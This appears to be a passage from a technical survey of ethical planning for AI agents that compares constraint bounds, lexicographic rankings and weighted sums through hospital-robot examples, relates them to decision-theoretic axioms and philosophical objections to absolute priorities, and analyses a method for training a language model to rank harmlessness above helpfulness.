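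Kolker and colleagues ran this version with Carla's theory alone and with Carla's theory tied with the ban on theft. The planner took 43.6 and 58.0 milliseconds and chose a plan with the same results both times. They describe it as a middle ground that is best for Carla within the budget. Its expected cost is apparently 18.387, a figure printed in the column for Hal's utility. This fits a plan in which Hal leaves the large sum and takes the insulin only if the money covers the cost. He then gets the insulin with probability 0.7 × 0.128, or about 9%, and

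0.0896 × 2 + 0.9104 × 20 = 18.387.

Taking the insulin whether or not the money covered it would cost less, 17.696, and succeed 12.8% of the time. The planner chooses a plan with a lower chance of success to reduce the risk to Carla, as the order of the stages requires. With a budget of 17.7, Hal would have to take the insulin regardless.

The plan's non-acceptability is zero even with the ban in force, because the planner compares only plans within the budget, and all of them involve some chance of theft. A score of zero therefore means only that no plan within the budget provides grounds, under any of the theories, for objecting to the chosen one.

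The printed algorithm also applies the budget to the remaining cost from every state, which is too strict when outcomes are uncertain. If Hal dies in the first step, the remaining 19 steps cost 19. This exceeds the budget of 18.5, so the algorithm would delete every plan, including the one the paper reports. The software presumably enforces the budget differently.

### Ranking values in logic

Grandi, Lorini and colleagues (2022), in *Logic-Based Ethical Planning*, rank individual values instead of theories. They write each value in temporal logic, which can express conditions such as "never do anything dangerous" or "eventually reach the destination". When no plan satisfies every value, the planner looks at the highest priority level on which two plans differ. The better plan is the one that satisfies every value that the other satisfies there and at least one more. (A second version counts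 the satisfied values, so that any two plans are comparable.)

Grandi and colleagues give the example of a hospital robot that delivers blood and finds a person in its way. It can ask the person to move, which causes a delay, or sound an air horn, which annoys people and is dangerous near the operating theatre. Avoiding danger ranks first and avoiding annoyance second. The designer then chooses where in this ranking to insert the robot's goals, which are to arrive and to arrive without delay. This position is called the degree of morality. If the goals come last, the robot asks the person to move. For an urgent delivery, the designer can rank the goals above avoiding annoyance, and the robot uses the horn unless it is near the theatre. They advise against ranking this robot's goals above avoiding danger.

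Arrival is thus one of the ranked values. If asking did not work, a robot that ranked its goals last would stay where it was, because sounding the horn would violate a higher-ranked value. A robot that ranked its goals first would arrive whenever any plan allowed it, since the outcome of every action in this model is certain.

Comparing two given plans is fast, but deciding whether a better plan exists is PSPACE-complete, so it is at least as hard as the NP-hard problem of finding the best deterministic plan under a slack. The logic is also less suited to values that a plan can satisfy to varying degrees.

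*Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values*, a later paper by Grandi, Lorini and Parker, adds uncertainty by having several agents act without knowing each other's plans. An agent can compare its plans by their best cases, their worst cases or how much blame it could incur, all without using probabilities. In the two-hour insulin case, Hal would wait under both the best-case and worst-case rules, however he ranked the two lives and the ban on theft. The best case of waiting is that both people live and nobody steals, and the worst case of stealing is that both die. Neither rule accounts for Hal's 16% chance of surviving the wait.

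## When a bound, a ranking and a weighted sum choose the same plan

With a bound of 0.5 disturbances per delivery, the hospital robot drives through the ward on half of its deliveries and takes 7 minutes on average. It behaves the same way if the hospital ranks minutes first and allows a slack of 3 minutes, because no plan that averages 7 minutes causes fewer than 0.5 disturbances per delivery. If one did, the robot could follow it on most deliveries and take the ward route on the others, which would bring the average below 7 minutes and still meet the bound. But 7 minutes is already the lowest average the bound allows. By the same argument, every bound τ between 0 and 1 has a matching slack of 6(1 − τ) minutes.

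In a weighted sum, the hospital charges the robot λ minutes for each disturbance. If w is again the share of deliveries through the ward, the average total is

4w + 10(1 − w) + λw = 10 + (λ − 6)w.

The robot therefore switches from the ward route to the way round at λ = 6, between the earlier penalties of 5.9 and 6.1 minutes. The even mixture is optimal only at exactly 6, where every mixture of the two routes has the same total, so no weight makes it the only optimal plan. Waking a patient on every delivery is also optimal at that weight.

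A bound and a slack that choose the same plan on one map can choose different plans on another. The next table shows the share of deliveries that go through the ward when the route around it becomes slower or closes. All four planners require the robot to arrive.

| Method | Way round takes 10 minutes | Way round takes 16 minutes | Way round closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 0.5 disturbances | 50% | 50% | No plan |
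| Disturbances first, slack of 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Minutes first, slack of 3 | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Weight of 8 minutes per disturbance | 0% | 100% | 100% |

A bound limits how many patients a hospital robot may wake, however long the delay. A ranking with a slack on minutes limits the delay instead, and a weighted sum sets how many minutes of delay are acceptable to avoid waking one more patient. A designer who tests all three on a single map may see no difference, and the robots may still behave very differently once building work changes the routes.

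### The price implied by a bound

The number 6 has a second meaning. If the hospital raises the bound by 0.1 disturbances, the average delivery becomes 0.6 minutes shorter, a rate of 6 minutes per disturbance. This rate is the shadow price of the bound, meaning the improvement in the objective for each unit by which the designer relaxes a constraint. It comes from the dual, a second linear program that has one unknown for each constraint of the original. For the robot the dual is

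```
maximise     μ − λτ
subject to   μ − λ ≤ 4        ward route
             μ ≤ 10           way round
             λ ≥ 0
```

For any bound τ between 0 and 1, the dual's solution is μ = 10 and λ = 6, so its value is 10 − 6τ, which equals the average delivery time. If the hospital limits average delivery time instead, the shadow price is the reciprocal of λ, one sixth of a disturbance per minute.

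Solvers return shadow prices along with the plan, which show a designer how much loosening a moral constraint slightly would improve the objective. Kok, in a paper for the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, found that common interactive methods for linear problems with several objectives usually show the decision-maker only part of the available trade-off information, and he used duality to supply more. For the self-driving car's first trip, the published results imply that each extra unit of tolerance lowered the price of morality by about 1.7 percentage points between tolerances of 0 and 3, and by 1.35 points between 6 and 9.

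A shadow price measures how much obeying the rule worsens the objective on this map, not how much the hospital values a patient's sleep. When the way round takes 16 minutes, the shadow price of the same bound is 12, although the patients sleep just as lightly. The hospital can still compare the shadow price with how much it values avoiding a disturbance, and a very high or very low price is a reason to reconsider the bound.

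If the robot may not choose at random, there are some plans that no weight will select. In the earlier corridor with three unequal detours, detour A takes 3 minutes and spares five patients, while B and C each take 2 minutes and spare three. With a slack of 4 minutes, the best deterministic plan takes B and C. Suppose instead that the hospital treats each patient spared as worth v minutes. B and C together do at least as well as A alone only if v is at least 1, and at those values taking all three detours is better still. The robot takes no detours when v is below 0.6, only A when v is between 0.6 and about 0.67, and all three above that.

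### Weights large enough to act as a ranking

A strict ranking needs no mixture, so a weighted sum is more likely to reproduce it. If the hospital ranks disturbances strictly first, the robot goes round, as it does with any weight above 6. A similar weight exists for every linear program whose feasible plans form a bounded region. Such a region has finitely many corners, and at least one of them is optimal. Let g be the smallest non-zero difference between two corners on the higher-ranked objective, and D the largest difference on the lower-ranked one. With a weight above D/g on the higher-ranked objective, no gain on the lower-ranked objective can make up for a loss on the higher-ranked one.

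In *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Zhong and Ye (2026) compute such a weight from the input. They study planning for the worst case when rewards and transition probabilities are uncertain. They write the successive steps of policy iteration, which repeatedly evaluates and improves a policy, into one linear program. Each step has to be settled before the next, so the steps form a long list of ranked objectives. The ranking comes from the order of the calculation and not from ethics, but the mathematics is the same.

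To merge n objectives into one, they multiply the first by Wⁿ⁻¹, the second by Wⁿ⁻², and so on down to 1. The coordinates of any corner are fractions with a common denominator of at most D_LP, and the objectives have whole-number coefficients. If two corners differ on an objective, they therefore differ by at least 1/D_LP². No objective can differ by more than 2AV, where A is the number of state-action pairs and V is a limit on the values. Zhong and Ye set

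W = 2AV·D_LP² + 2.

If we divide the difference between two corners' weighted sums by the weight of the first objective on which the corners differ, the lower objectives together contribute at most 2AV/(W − 1). This is less than 1/D_LP², so they cannot reverse the comparison.

For the hospital robot, the corners are the two routes, the common denominator is 1, and no delivery takes more than 10 minutes. The same method gives a weight of 22, which is safe but higher than necessary. The weights become enormous when there are many objectives. A model with ten state-action pairs and a discount factor of 0.9 needs 1,454 ranked objectives in Zhong and Ye's construction, and the largest weight has more than 1,900 digits, far beyond the limit of about 309 digits for ordinary floating-point numbers. The construction proves that a single linear program exists, but a designer with three or four ranked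 goals would do better to solve the programs one after another.

Sherali and Soyster's *Preemptive and nonpreemptive multi-objective programming* (1983) examines the relationships between ranked and weighted programs and presents counterexamples. A curved trade-off makes a counterexample easy to build. Suppose the robot can choose any speed s between 0 and 1 on a shared corridor, where a delivery takes 10 − 6s minutes and causes s² disturbances. If minimizing disturbances ranks strictly first, the robot sets s to 0. If the robot instead minimizes delivery time plus M times the disturbances, where M is at least 3, it sets s to 3/M. A weight of 300 gives a speed of 0.01, and a larger weight brings the speed closer to zero, but no finite weight makes it zero. A small increase in speed from zero saves time and causes almost no disturbance, so there is no smallest difference g for the weight to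 overcome.

### Preferences that no single number can represent

A designer can often find a weight for one known model, but might want a single reward that expresses the ranking in every model. The standard account of when a single number is enough comes from von Neumann and Morgenstern. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with their probabilities, and has four axioms:

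- Completeness: of any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if p is at least as good as q, and q at least as good as r, then p is at least as good as r.
- Independence: if someone mixes two lotteries with the same third lottery in the same proportion, the better one stays better.
- Continuity: if p is better than q and q is better than r, some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q.

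Anyone whose preferences satisfy all four axioms acts as if maximising the expected value of one number. Hausner proved in 1954 that without Continuity, preferences can still be represented by giving each lottery a list of numbers and comparing two lotteries by the first number on which their lists differ. His theorem does not specify the length of the list.

Shakerinava and colleagues identify a condition, which they call Safety First, under which the list has exactly two entries. It assumes one outcome so bad that a lottery with any chance of it, however small, is worse than every lottery without it. If the outcomes are a delivery in 4 minutes, a delivery in 10 minutes and a fatal accident, Continuity implies that some small risk of the accident would make the gamble on the fast delivery exactly as good as the slow one. Under Safety First, no risk makes the two equal, because the gamble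 is better at zero risk and worse at any risk above zero, even one in a billion.

If Continuity still holds among the safe outcomes, each plan gets two numbers. The first is its probability of staying safe, minus 1. Shakerinava and colleagues describe the second as the expected utility given safety, though their formula multiplies that utility by the probability of safety. Both versions rank plans the same way, because the planner uses the second number only when two plans are equally safe.

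To turn these numbers into rewards for individual steps, they add the Memorylessness axiom, under which past events do not affect preferences about the future. The axiom excludes some of the planners described earlier, such as the one by Zhang and colleagues that ranks the worst single step first.

A designer can use this result to test whether a single numerical reward is enough. If the hospital would accept some small chance of waking a patient to save 6 minutes, its preferences about disturbances satisfy Continuity and a single reward is enough. It needs a ranked reward only for a harm that it would not risk at any probability. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that such cases may be less common in practice, and that a simpler single reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. The calculation of large weights confirms this for finite linear programs.

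### What a ranking keeps and a bound gives up

A strict ranking violates only Continuity, whereas a bound also violates Independence. Under a bound of 0.5, the hospital prefers the robot's even mixture of the two routes to always going round, because the mixture is faster. These plans differ on only half of the deliveries, so Independence implies that using the ward is better than going round. The hospital also prefers the mixture to always using the ward, because always using the ward exceeds the bound. These plans also differ on only half of the deliveries, so Independence implies that going round is better than using the ward, which contradicts the first conclusion.

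A ranking with slack has the same defect, because its later programs contain bounds. The next table compares the methods for finite discounted models.

| Method | Continuity | Independence | Some best plan is deterministic | One plan is best from every start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Strict ranking | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bound, or ranking with slack | No | No | Not always | Not always |

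The last column matters when a robot has several starting points. Suppose half of all deliveries begin at a second store, from which the robot disturbs nobody. If the bound is an average of 0.5 disturbances per delivery, the robot may take the ward route every time it starts at the pharmacy. If the hospital then closes the second store, the robot may take the ward route only half the time, although nothing between the pharmacy and the ward has changed. Under a strict ranking, the robot's choice at the pharmacy does not depend on the second store.

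Replanning causes a related problem. In the earlier corridor with ten junctions, a robot that replans at every junction with a new slack of 3 minutes can take all ten 1-minute detours and arrive 10 minutes late. To avoid this, it has to keep track of how much slack it has used. A robot with a strict ranking can replan any number of times without changing the value of its plan.

The proof by Shakerinava and colleagues assumes that every component of the reward has a discount factor below 1. In their Safety First reward, the safety component is not discounted, so the theorem as stated does not cover that reward. The conclusion still holds if the other component is discounted, because the planner can delete every action that lowers the best achievable chance of staying safe. All the remaining policies are equally safe, and choosing among them is an ordinary discounted problem. The paper does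 not include this step.

### Any risk, however small

Philosophers have objected to strict moral priority because of the feature that Safety First describes. Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, consider a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot the skier, but nobody knows for certain whether he means to kill them. If he does not, shooting him would intentionally kill an innocent person, which some theories forbid absolutely. If any chance of his innocence forbids the shot, the ten people die even if that chance is one in a million.

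In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) argues that theories of this kind risk becoming irrelevant, absurdly demanding or paradoxical. If the prohibition applies only when the wrong is certain, it hardly ever applies, because people are rarely certain. If it applies at any probability above zero, it determines every decision. A hospital robot that ranks injury strictly above time would accept a day's delay to lower the chance of an injury by one in a billion.

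Continuity rules out this behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* restates the axiom for permissible actions, saying that an impermissible option remains impermissible when the probabilities change very slightly. The entry also points out that tiny chances of extreme outcomes cause trouble for theories that maximise expected value. A finite weight in a weighted sum is therefore not enough to avoid the problem. If the ward route saves 6 minutes and carries a one-in-a-million risk of injury, the robot avoids it whenever an injury counts as more than 6 million minutes, or about 11 years, of delay. If a designer raises the weight until the weighted sum chooses the same plans as the ranking, the planner will be as excessively cautious as it would be with the ranking.

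### Risks that are acceptable only one at a time

Ignoring the prohibition whenever the risk is below a threshold can allow each of two actions but not the pair, which is the paradox in Huemer's third case. Suppose the threshold is 5%, and two skiers on separate slopes each threaten ten people. Each skier has a 4% chance of being innocent, independently of the other. Shooting either one is permissible, but shooting both is not, because the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 7.8%.

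The planners with moral constraints seem to have an answer, because they evaluate a whole policy rather than each action. If the two shots belong to one policy, the planner applies the limit to both together. With a limit of 0.05 on the expected number of innocent people shot, the best plan shoots one skier for certain and the other with probability 0.25. If the planner isn't allowed to choose at random, it saves one group from the avalanche and not the other, although the two cases are identical. Evaluating the whole policy removes the contradiction, but this result is hard to defend to the group that isn't saved.

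The answer also depends on where a policy begins and ends. Suppose each trip through the ward has a 1 in 20,000 chance of injuring a patient, and the limit is 1 in 10,000 per policy. If a policy covers one delivery, the robot may always use the ward, and after 1,000 deliveries the chance of at least one injury is about 5%. If a policy covers all 1,000 deliveries, the robot may use the ward only twice. An operator could restart the planner every morning to get a new allowance, and two hospitals could each stay within the limit even though their combined risk exceeds it.

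The hospital could let the limit grow with the number of deliveries. A limit of one expected injury per 10,000 deliveries sets the same standard however the operator divides the work, because expected numbers add up. But this is an accepted accident rate and doesn't cap the total number of injuries. A weighted sum avoids the paradox for the same reason. If the benefit of each shot exceeds its expected moral penalty, the benefit of both exceeds their combined penalty. But someone then has to state how many lives saved would justify a given chance of killing an innocent person, and an absolute prohibition was meant to avoid that comparison.

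*Moral priorities under risk* (2020) argues that theories with strict priorities can give satisfactory guidance in risky situations. For a planner, the least damaging strict ranking is probably one that covers only a few grave harms and ignores differences in risk too small for the model to estimate. Risks below that threshold can still add up across policies, so somebody has to keep track of them.

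### A language model trained to put harmlessness first

The same order of priorities appears in the training of language models. Huang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *SPA*, want a model to be harmless first and helpful second, for example when a user mentions thoughts of self-harm. A flat refusal would be harmless but of little use to that person. The training works in four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to each question and scores them from 1 to 10 for harmlessness and for helpfulness.
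2. It writes an improved answer and scores that too.
3. A filter discards the question unless the improved answer beats all the others on both scores. It also discards questions on which the scores vary too much or not at all.
4. The model trains on pairs of answers. The preferred answer in each pair is the more harmless one or, if the two are equally harmless, the more helpful one.

Huang and colleagues trained two small models from 2023 and 2024. The table shows the average scores that two larger models gave one of them, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on questions from the SafeRLHF dataset. The middle row gives the scores for a variant that uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method for training on pairs.

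| Version | Harmless (GPT-4o) | Helpful (GPT-4o) | Harmless (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | Helpful (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.62 | 5.23 | 8.52 | 5.74 |
| SPA with DPO | 9.96 | 5.80 | 8.53 | 5.69 |
| SPA | 9.90 | 7.14 | 9.48 | 7.13 |

SPA improved both the helpfulness and harmlessness scores with both judges. With GPT-4o as judge, a strict ranking that puts harmlessness first would choose the DPO variant, which scored 9.96 on harmlessness to SPA's 9.90. Huang and colleagues prefer SPA for its overall trade-off, which is a weighted judgement. SPA has the higher weighted average unless harmlessness counts more than about 22 times as much as helpfulness. The 0.06 difference may well be noise, and SPA scored clearly higher on both measures with Claude as judge.

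In a ranked linear program with no slack, greater helpfulness could never reduce harmlessness. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot solve such a program for a neural network, because training does not reliably find the most harmless model. They approximate the ranking with pairs, and the training does not stop a gain in helpfulness on one question from making an answer to another question more harmful.

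Two details of the method weaken the ranking further. Training gives a pair of answers more weight when their total scores are further apart, and the total counts harmlessness and helpfulness equally. If one answer is 3 points more harmless and 3 points less helpful than another, the totals are equal and the pair has no effect, even though the ranking is meant to settle this kind of conflict. The filter also removes questions for which the model found no answer that was better in both harmlessness and helpfulness.

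An appendix offers a proof that the method captures the strict order. The proof adds the scores with a large weight on harmlessness, much as Zhong and Ye merge their objectives. For whole-number scores from 1 to 10, the published formula requires a weight above 20, although any weight above 9 would be enough. The proof shows that the ideal trained model gives a better answer a higher probability than a worse one, provided that the original model had little bias between them. It also assumes a different training loss from the one used in the experiments.

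Even if the proof applied, a higher probability would be a much weaker guarantee than that of a planner with a strict ranking, which never chooses a plan that is worse on the first objective. In the proof, each answer's probability is its original probability multiplied by e^(u/T), where u is the weighted score and T sets how strongly the scores count. Take a weight of 21 on harmlessness and a T of 10, and compare an answer that scores 9 for harmlessness and 2 for helpfulness with one that scores 8 and 10. If these are the only two answers and were equally likely at first, the trained model still gives the more harmful one about 21% of the time. If the original model gave the more harmful answer four times as often as the other, that answer remains more likely after training.

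The average scores don't rule out rare but serious failures either. The test set had 500 questions, so the average could be 9.90 even if five answers received the lowest possible score for harmlessness.
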